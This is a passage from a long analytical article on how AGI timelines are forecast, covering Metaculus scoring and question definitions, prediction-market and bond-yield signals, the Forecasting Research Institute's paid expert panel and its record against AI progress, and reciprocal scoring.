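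Some forecasters probably answer according to their own idea of AGI instead of rereading the criteria. That mistake would cost them money on Kalshi, but on Metaculus they lose no points until the question resolves.

A looser definition has the opposite drawback of leaving a great deal to the judgment of whoever resolves the question. The Manifold user RemNi asked, for each of the coming years, whether AGI would arrive before then, and defined it as a system that "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". *Forecasting AGI*, a post comparing the two sites, finds this definition closer to what people mean by AGI, and suggests that the different criteria may explain why the forecasts differ.

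### How the forecast date has moved

These forecasts can change quickly, as they have on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The Decoder reported that the expected date moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year in the early 2020s. In December 2024, the median was 11 December 2026, two years away. In June 2026, forecasters gave 23 June 2028, again two years away. Later in 2026, the median moved earlier, to September 2027.

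The question was therefore still open well after January 2026, and forecasters in late 2024 had given it a 25% chance of resolving by September 2025. Neither miss proves that the forecasts were bad, since events with a 25% chance usually don't happen. But AI improved a lot over those two years, so part of the delay may come from the tests, which AI companies don't need to pass to sell their products.

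Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened in August 2020. The table shows the question's median and the dates between which forecasters put the middle half of the probability. The first two rows come from the question itself and a February 2025 copy of it.

| When | Median date | Middle half | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 7 |
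| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 7½ |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 4 |

In between, the median was April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March, according to Longterm Wiki.

The median came forward by 21 months in about two months, went back by 38, and then came forward by 31. A forecast that already took account of everything known should move only on surprises. There were surprises in AI during this time, but forecasters may also have overreacted to each of them. The people forecasting may also have changed. Metaculus's community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so recently active users can move it while others forget about the question. Between the first two rows of the table, the number of forecasters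 rose from 1,437 to 1,499.

Kalshi's prices from April 2026 seem high compared with these dates. Its traders gave a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2029. The Metaculus median a month earlier was September 2032, so its users must have put the chance of a general AI system by the end of 2029 below 50%, and probably nearer a third. Both forecasts could be right, because OpenAI can announce AGI without having a system that can assemble a model Ferrari, which the Metaculus question requires. The comparison can't show whether money or points produced the better forecast.

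### Points that shrink until 2199

Metaculus scores a forecast for as long as it stands. Besides the peer score, it uses a baseline score, which compares a forecast with one that spreads probability evenly over all answers. For a yes/no question, the baseline score is 100 × log₂(2*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer. A 50% forecast therefore scores 0, while giving 80% to an answer scores 68 if that answer is correct and −132 if it is wrong.

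The site then averages the score over the whole time the question was due to be open, which rewards forecasting early and updating when there is news. In an example from Metaculus, a question is open for five days and resolves "yes". A user makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

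Counting zeros after an early resolution has a drastic effect on the AGI question, because Metaculus scheduled it to close on 24 December 2199.

Suppose the question resolves on its current median date, 8 November 2030. It will then have been open for about 10 years out of a planned 179, so 94% of the period being averaged will count as zeros. The best possible baseline score on a date question is 183, but someone who held a perfect forecast from the first day in 2020 would earn only about 10 points. Someone who arrives in December 2026 and holds a perfect forecast until AGI arrives would earn 4. Both scores are below 13, the average baseline score on date and number questions in late 2023.

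The reward for updating is even smaller. A forecaster who improves their score by 50 points and keeps it there for a year gains about 0.3 points in the final average. Returning to the question every month to account for the news is therefore not worth the time for a forecaster who wants points.

Metaculus scores date questions only by how much probability a forecaster placed exactly on the date that proved correct. This rule is still proper, but it gives no credit for being close, so a forecaster who concentrates on dates a few months too early may score no better than one who is decades off.

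Medals take even longer. Metaculus ranks users over periods of one, two, five, ten or more years. According to its *Medals FAQ*, each question belongs to the shortest period that contains both its opening and its planned closing date, even if it resolves early. Under this rule, a correct AGI forecast can count only towards a ranking that ends in 2199 or later.

The rule has a good reason, which Metaculus illustrates with ten five-year questions. Each has a 50% chance of resolving "yes" this week and otherwise resolves "no" at the end of the five years. An optimist who gives all ten a 99% chance will look brilliant next week, when the five resolved questions are all "yes", but will look bad after five years, when the other five resolve "no". If Metaculus awarded medals as soon as questions resolved, people who predicted AGI too confidently would gain the same advantage whenever a predicted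 event happened early.

The site does reward other work on the AGI question every year. A question's author gets credit towards an annual medal based on how many people forecast on it that year, and commenters earn medals based on that year's upvotes. A user who wants recognition this year would therefore do better to write a good argument about AGI than to forecast it well. The two AGI questions had about 670 and 680 comments in the second half of 2026.

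About 1,900 people forecast anyway. They may enjoy it, want to clarify their own thinking, or like contributing to a number that journalists quote. Points were never a strong motive. A well-known blogger and Metaculus user wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2022 that nobody deciding whether to trust him had ever asked for his score. But this voluntary effort goes mostly to the headline question. According to Metaculus, only 28 people had forecast American employment five years after AGI, and 17 had forecast income per person counting digital people.

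### Can points come sooner?

When Metaculus redesigned its scores, it considered ranking users by their forecasts at one fixed moment, such as 10% of the way through a question's life. This would reward judgement instead of constant updating. For the AGI question, the 10% mark falls in 2038, well after the date of the current median forecast.

The obvious remedy is to ask about nearer deadlines. A question on whether a system will pass the four tests by the end of 2027, closing on that date, would give forecasters their full scores within about a year. Metaculus already has some short-term questions about AGI, though they concern announcements rather than test results. In October 2025, its forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim AGI by the end of that year. Metaculus also resolved as "no" a question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 an AGI within 30 days of its release.

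A series of annual questions has the opposite bias to the one that gives the optimist early success, because every year without AGI rewards the people who gave the lowest probability. Someone who says 1% each year will outscore someone who says 10% every year until AGI arrives. Under the logarithmic score, the sceptic gains about 14 points on the other forecaster in each year without AGI and loses about 330 in the year it arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance each year, the forecaster who says 10% will be ahead in the long run, but there is a 35% chance that the sceptic will still lead after a decade.

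Metaculus could also ask the users who are most often right about near-term events what they think about distant ones, as Astral Codex Ten suggests. This rewards accuracy on questions that can be checked soon and assumes that the skill carries over to distant ones. The assumption is weakest for AGI, because skill at predicting next quarter's benchmark scores may help very little in predicting when AI will meet a definition that depends on robots and adversarial judges.

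*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting system that would give provisional scores to forecasts on claims that won't resolve for decades. These scores would be based on intermediate indicators, other people's forecasts and later changes in the consensus, and would be kept separate from scores based on facts. They would give AGI forecasters an incentive this year, but they would also reward guessing what the crowd will think next, and a crowd that moves its median by three years in eight months may be easier to predict than AGI. A paid panel avoids this problem by paying people for the forecast itself.

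### Bond yields as a forecast of AGI

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that a far larger market, the bond market, already prices the arrival of AGI. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices reflect what investors know.) About $1 trillion of US government bonds changes hands on an average day. They argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher than they are.

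The reasoning starts from why people save. If you expect to be much richer in ten years, an extra dollar will matter less to you then than it does now, so you would sooner spend it. If you expect to be dead, there is no point in saving at all. In either case people save less and try to borrow more, and interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the textbook version,

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *h*,

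where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, *θ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. Take *ρ* = 1% and *θ* = 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year raises it to 31%. Growth of 2% with a 10% yearly chance of extinction makes it 13%.

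This would avoid having to define AGI or decide when it has arrived. Bonds pay interest, so the money isn't idle. Even someone who expects extinction could benefit beforehand by borrowing money and spending it, since they would not expect to repay it. Chow and colleagues also show that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates across countries. When they wrote, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.5%, and they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Anyone who disagreed could bet against long-term bonds. A 30-year bond with a single payment at the end loses about a quarter of its value if its yield rises by one percentage point.

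The strength of the evidence depends on the probability in question. Suppose transformative AI would make a bond's repayment worthless to its owner, because the owner would be dead or enormously rich. If the AI has a probability *p* of arriving before the bond matures in *T* years, the bond is worth 1 − *p* times its normal price, which adds −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to the yearly yield.

| Chance of transformative AI before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
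|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

Ten-year real yields were around 2% for much of 2025. If investors had then believed in a 50% chance of a drastic transformation within ten years, the yield without AI would have had to be about −5%, which is hardly credible. A 20% chance would imply a yield without AI of about zero, close to its level for much of the 2010s. Bond yields are good evidence that investors did not think a transformation was as likely as not by 2035, but investors may still have taken the possibility seriously.

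They also conflict less with Metaculus than they seem to. Metaculus users who expect a general AI system in 2030 also expect the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years later, and give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct by then. Only 35 people made the growth forecast, but it is far below 30%. If growth climbed evenly from 3% to 7.4% over the five years after November 2030, and consumption kept pace, the formula would add about 1.5 percentage points to a ten-year yield today. Government deficits or central bank policy can easily move yields by that much.

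Other objections are that neither households nor funds can easily correct the yield if it is wrong. Households can't borrow for thirty years at the government's rate to pay for holidays, so people who expect to be rich or dead have only a limited effect on rates. A fund can bet against bonds, but it profits only when other investors come round to its view. If that happens a month before AGI, the fund has paid to hold its position for years and has only a month to use the winnings. The five-year contract priced at 20 cents has the same weakness, but the bond market is also too large for a few believers to move.

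Markets can also miss things that attentive people see coming. The S&P 500 share index reached a record on 19 February 2020, weeks after Covid-19 shut down Wuhan. Chow and colleagues can reply that this mistake lasted only weeks, while anyone convinced that AGI will arrive soon has had years to persuade investors or profit from the market's error.

A more basic objection is that AI might push interest rates down. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more. If most of the gains go to a few owners of AI companies, the typical saver may not expect to be richer. The textbook formula assumes one representative person who receives the average gain, and that average may be an especially poor guide to what most savers expect from AGI.

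### Yields when new models come out

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the connection in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release made investors expect a boom or a catastrophe sooner, long-term yields should have risen.

On average, bond yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated in long-term bonds. It appeared in inflation-protected bonds as well as ordinary government and corporate ones, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. In the standard model, the fall means investors either lowered their expectations for growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty about growth did not explain the fall.

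Investors may have expected more from the new models than they got. Bond prices respond to surprises, so a long-awaited release can disappoint even if it sets records. A trader who wants to know whether AGI is closer would need to separate the model's quality from what the market had expected of it, and can't infer that expectation from yields.

The sample is also small for such a noisy market. By the table's arithmetic, a release that raised the chance of transformative AI within ten years from 20% to 22% would add about 0.25 percentage points to a ten-year yield. Ten-year yields often move by 0.06 points in a day, which implies typical swings of about 0.23 points over three weeks, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over many releases reduces that noise, but the major laboratories released only a limited number of important models in two years, and some came out in the same weeks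 as news about inflation or jobs.

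## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a paid panel on multi-year questions

The Forecasting Research Institute pays members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for making forecasts, so they don't have to wait for a question to resolve, whether that happens next year or in 2100. But they earn the same fee for a careless answer as for a careful one. LEAP began in June 2025 and should run for at least three years, with a new survey about every month. AI progress has already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts, including some for 2030.

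### Who is on the panel

The institute looked for people whom policymakers would likely consult about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Twelve had appeared on Time magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

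The same surveys go to about 1,400 members of the American public and to 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. This lets the institute compare people who know AI with skilled forecasters and with people who have neither kind of expertise.

The panel's main lists held about 4,000 experts, but only 280 of them (7%) completed a survey. In the industry group, the share was 3.5%. Most of the rest of the 339 participants came through referrals. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered.

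Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for traits the institute didn't record. For example, laboratory employees who have time for a monthly survey may see AI progress differently from colleagues who don't.

### What panellists earn

Experts who complete every survey earn $2,000 a year, and superforecasters who do so earn $1,000. The hourly rates below are based on the fee and the median time spent on each survey.

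| Group | Fee per survey | Median time | Fee per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

The true hourly rates are lower, because the timer stops when a panellist leaves the page, even to look something up. But superforecasters spend twice as long for half the money, so the fee probably has little to do with how hard people work.

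A flat fee rewards haste. An expert who finishes in 20 minutes earns $500 an hour, while one who takes two hours earns $83. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spends about eight minutes on each, including writing an explanation. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes the forecasts he made after joining the panel in August 2025 as "rushed". The institute removes only people who average under 15 minutes a survey and under ten words an explanation. In the first three waves, it removed two experts and 35 members of the public.

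On top of the fee, the institute offers prizes for accuracy. It uses the Brier score for probabilities and the squared error for single estimates. On many questions, though, panellists give three numbers: a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. If *q* is the number a panellist gives for percentile *τ* and *y* is the result, the penalty is

*τ*(*y* − *q*) if the result is higher, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if it is lower.

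Suppose a panellist's 75th percentile for a benchmark score is 60%. The penalty is 0.75 × 20 = 15 points if the result is 80%, but only 0.25 × 20 = 5 points if it is 40%. The panellist therefore does best by giving the number they think has a 25% chance of being too low. Unlike Metaculus's rule for date questions, this rule gives credit for being close.

However, it gives panellists little reason to think about extreme outcomes. Two panellists may both put their 75th percentile at 60%, even though one thinks a result of 90% is impossible and the other gives it a one-in-five chance. They will receive the same score whatever happens. Sudden jumps to extreme results ruined the Hypermind forecasts in 2022.

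Murphy and colleagues left the full method for adjusting scores between questions to a later update, so panellists in the first waves could not have worked out how much an extra hour of research might earn them. They acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage exaggeration. The first survey also offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations. People and AI models judge the explanations, and the institute keeps the criteria secret so that panellists don't tailor their answers to them.

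### Which questions a bonus can reach

Accuracy prizes depend on resolution, and the questions differ a great deal in when they resolve.

| Question | Dates | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 | Scores that Epoch AI publishes |
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem? | End of 2027, 2030 and 2040 | A report from the Clay Mathematics Institute |
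| Has AI progress been slow, moderate or rapid? | End of 2030 | A vote of the panel |
| Will most panellists agree that AGI exists? | Any time before 2100 | The panel's opinion |
| How large will AI's impact be by 2040? | None | Nothing |

Three years of surveys would end in mid-2028. By then, the institute could award prizes for forecasts for the first two FrontierMath dates and the first Millennium date. For later dates, panellists have to trust that the institute will still exist and pay them. On the last question, panellists could win money only for a good explanation.

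If no public data exist when a question comes due, the institute plans to ask the panellists for their best estimate of the true value. It is also considering methods such as reciprocal scoring for rewarding answers to intersubjective questions, where the correct answer is what other people will say or judge.

The panel does not try to collect confidential information. Several panellists skip questions on which they have inside information, which protects their employers but leaves out the kind of information a cash market would attract.

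### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

| What panellists forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
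| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath score passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. The experts expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, and a model reached that almost five years early. Their forecasts for task length and revenue were off by less.

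Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, covers about 18 months of forecasts. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18. He has a stake in the subject, having argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he also lists his own misses. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panellists did. The score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion may have been too high.

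The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert substantially underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the same pattern on benchmarks in an earlier tournament, where superforecasters were again slower than specialists.

These failures are less damning than they look. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong years before its deadline, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline, so a check of 2030 forecasts in 2026 can find only the ones that were too low. The four misses are also related. The same new models raised the scores in mathematics and programming and earned the revenue, so the misses count as perhaps one or two surprises rather than four.

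The LiveCodeBench figure is based on a test set of only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Its score of 33% was therefore five times the previous best, but it solved only two more problems than the earlier models had between them. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

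Bad background information may explain another miss. Most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of American work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. But the institute had told panellists that the share in late 2024 was 2%. That figure came from an early draft of a study, and a later version gave a higher range, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised method, the share grew by only about 40%, so panellists overestimated the growth even though their forecast for 2025 was too low.

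The panellists' starting point for FrontierMath was also low. The institute showed them a best score of 19%, which Epoch AI had measured in April 2025. Respondents to AI Digest's survey, which Epoch AI analysed, started from 24% and forecast the 2025 score almost exactly, although they were unpaid and could earn only a place in a ranking.

Todd offers a further explanation from his own mistakes. He had expected a rise from 2% to 4% to be followed by a rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress would have meant another doubling, to 20%. In early 2025 he was also unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, and often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of the year and forecast better afterwards. He noticed them by seeing the results, and a larger prize might not have helped him notice them any sooner.

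A forecast can also score badly because an event is confirmed only after the question's deadline. One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, who had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But the question resolves "yes" only on a credible report from the Clay Institute, and formal validation could take several years. If it takes until 2028, the 2027 question will resolve "no", and Todd's 7% will earn a better score than a forecast of 90%.

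Forecasters have been more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one.

### How views moved in nine months

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat a question from the first wave. Panellists compared AI's expected impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each level represents a much larger impact than the one below.

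According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expected level among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individuals stayed close to their first answer, though about 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

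Only a panel can show this, because the same people answered twice. When the Metaculus median moves, some of the change may come from different people forecasting. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed just over half of the gap between the two groups. The repeated question is the one that can never be resolved, so the institute can measure how much people changed their minds but not whether their new forecasts were more accurate.

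The same survey included a question on AGI, which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

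These dates all assume that the panel will eventually agree. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 80% × 50%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057. (Multiplying medians is not exact, but it is close enough here.) In late 2026, the Metaculus median for a general AI system was 2030, although that question also requires robotics. The gap of more than two decades probably reflects both who answered and what they had to predict. Beating most professionals in every office occupation is harder than passing four tests, and LEAP's panellists also have to estimate when their colleagues will agree that it has happened.

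On shorter horizons, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened, the longest tasks AI had been measured completing at that rate were 1.5 hours long. Eighteen days later, while the survey was still open, METR, which runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

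### Catastrophe forecasts in wave 9

In wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists were asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. They gave separate answers for slow and for rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
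|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Without any assumption about progress, the experts' forecasts were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of similar forecasts by AI models. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. AI's share was roughly 30% under slow progress.

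Panellists thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

The fee is the main reason these catastrophe figures exist, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.08%. Nobody can check the forecasts for rapid progress unless progress is rapid, and if it is moderate, nobody can check either column. A catastrophe on this scale would leave most people alive, so the institute could in principle still pay the winners.

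The explanations are more informative than the score would be. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into action. A reader can look for evidence on that point now, without waiting until 2050.

One wave 9 question nearly resolved early. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, so it did not restrict an initial release.

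### A 23% chance of rapid progress?

To combine the two columns of the catastrophe table into one forecast, a reader needs the probability of rapid progress. The panel seemed to have supplied it in its first wave. The first version of the white paper said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by the end of 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But panellists had not been answering that question. The wording was:

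"what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030?

That is a forecast of a vote. Suppose a panellist thinks the chance of rapid progress is *p*. If it happens, they expect a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect a share *b* to choose it anyway. The share they should predict is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Three people with quite different views of AI can all arrive at 23%.

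| Chance of rapid progress | Would choose "rapid" if it happens | Would choose "rapid" if it doesn't | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 85% | 15% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 33% | 60% | 5% | 23% |

In the second row, the answer equals the panellist's own probability because that person expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. Unanimity is unlikely because each scenario combines many abilities. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and robots fix the plumbing in any home in the world. If AI surpasses every programmer by 2030 but robots still can't fix a pipe, some panellists will call that rapid and others moderate.

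Panellists may also have interpreted the question differently. The person in the first row would write 23% for the expected share, 15% for the most likely share and 11% for their own probability of rapid progress. The squared-error score rewards reporting the expected share, but the scenarios run to several pages, and a panellist could easily forget the exact wording by the end. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

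After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Comments under its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, record the correction there as well. The institute defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes. It also pointed out that its main findings rest on other evidence.

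Both points are fair, but neither shows what the experts believed in 2025. The institute could have asked each panellist for their own probability, unscored, and then for a scored forecast of the panel's vote. Its later AGI question is better because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but the answer still mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel.

The difference affects the catastrophe forecasts. If every scenario short of rapid progress carries the same risk as slow progress, an 11% chance of rapid progress implies a catastrophe risk of about 0.18% by 2030, while a 33% chance implies 0.38%.

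Another complaint about the institute's summaries concerned wave 5, on when AI would match superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's post made superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters and has a stake in the answer, but in both disputes readers had to read the full question or report to learn what panellists had said.

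### What the fees buy

If every panellist completed a survey, the fees would come to about $72,700, or between $12,000 and $14,500 per question. Actual fees are lower because people drop out. The number of experts who finished fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4%. But the estimate excludes prizes and staff. By comparison, Steinhardt's contest offered $5,000 per benchmark, and the Samotsvety group charged about $2,500 for one forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) likewise says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

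Experts account for $56,500 of the $72,700, and superforecasters for $5,000. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agree, so a sponsor who wanted only a forecast could ask the superforecasters alone, for about $1,000 a question. That would have given slightly worse forecasts of benchmarks in 2025. The larger sum mainly buys the opinions of people policymakers already listen to, which may be worth more to the institute's funders than a small gain in accuracy.

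Paying panellists also gets answers to questions that volunteers neglect. Only 28 Metaculus users had forecast American employment five years after AGI, while hundreds of LEAP panellists answered an employment question in the first wave. By the tenth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they were forecasting life expectancy.

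A panel shows how much forecasters disagree, which a market price would not. On the Millennium question, the median was 60%, but a quarter of experts gave over 81% and another quarter gave under 30%. For questions where panellists gave percentiles, Murphy and colleagues divided the total variance of the forecasts into the average variance within each person's forecast and the variance between different people's forecasts. Across all such questions, 49% came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Such disagreement is a good reason to read the explanations, of which experts and superforecasters wrote over 600,000 words in the first three waves.

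The panel has no way to give more influence to people who are usually right. In a market, someone who thought the FrontierMath forecasts were far too low could have kept buying until the price moved. On the panel, Todd's answer counts about as much as any other expert's, so it barely changes the median. The institute could make accuracy matter more by moving some of the flat fee into bonuses. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes a panel that pays $200 for a six-month stage and another $300 to members in the top accuracy tier.

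Alternatively, the institute could give extra weight to people with good records, and it plans to study whether accuracy on early questions predicts anything about later ones. The first evidence is discouraging. Among members of the public whose accuracy the institute had measured in other studies, past accuracy was only weakly related to forecasts about AI (correlations between −0.2 and 0.27). On the Millennium question, the less accurate forecasters expected faster progress, so giving them less weight would probably have made the forecast worse.

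Records from the panel's own questions will be more relevant, but so far AI has done better than expected in nearly all the surprises on benchmarks. If the institute selected the panellists whose forecasts were closest on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, it would get the people who expected the most from AI, whether through good judgement or habitual optimism. It will be able to tell the two apart only after AI falls short of expectations on some questions.

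## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and scoring by other people's forecasts

Before LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to reward careful work on catastrophe forecasts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) by paying people to predict what other forecasters would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, lets an organiser pay within days for a forecast about 2100. It did well in a test on short-term questions whose answers people could research. But forecasters already know that they disagree about AI extinction, and a good score on that topic may mean only that someone knows the other forecasters' opinions.

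### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the procedure:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into groups that can't communicate with each other.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of another group.
3. The organiser pays each person more the smaller the squared distance between their answer and that median.

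The method relies on the truth being the easiest answer to agree on. Two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city, with no way to contact each other, might both go to the main railway station. Economists call such a place a Schelling point. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the Schelling point. A forecaster who knows nothing about the other group's habits can only study the evidence and assume the other group is doing the same.

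But people can also agree on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all build serious models and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero without doing any work. Each outcome is stable because a forecaster who changes their answer alone loses the prize. If everyone knows that one of the three always builds a serious model, and expects all serious models to give the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

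This argument works only if the prize requires unanimity. Under the squared-distance rule that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice, one diligent person isn't enough. If eleven people in a group of twelve say zero and one says 500 million, the median is still zero, and the other group does best by predicting zero. The organiser therefore has to choose people who care about being right and has to make their effort visible. Karger and colleagues suggest requiring everyone to contribute to team discussions and asking outside judges to rate the explanations.

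Private information is another difficulty. A forecaster who finds an obscure but important article has an incentive to ignore it if the other group is unlikely to see it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 will miss it 0.5% of the time, compared with 28% for a team of 12. An employee's confidential test results would probably never reach the other team, so reciprocal scoring is a poor way to collect secrets from AI laboratories.

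Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance. To prevent this, the organiser can keep membership anonymous, or use several groups and compare each forecaster with randomly chosen members of the other groups.

### A randomised comparison

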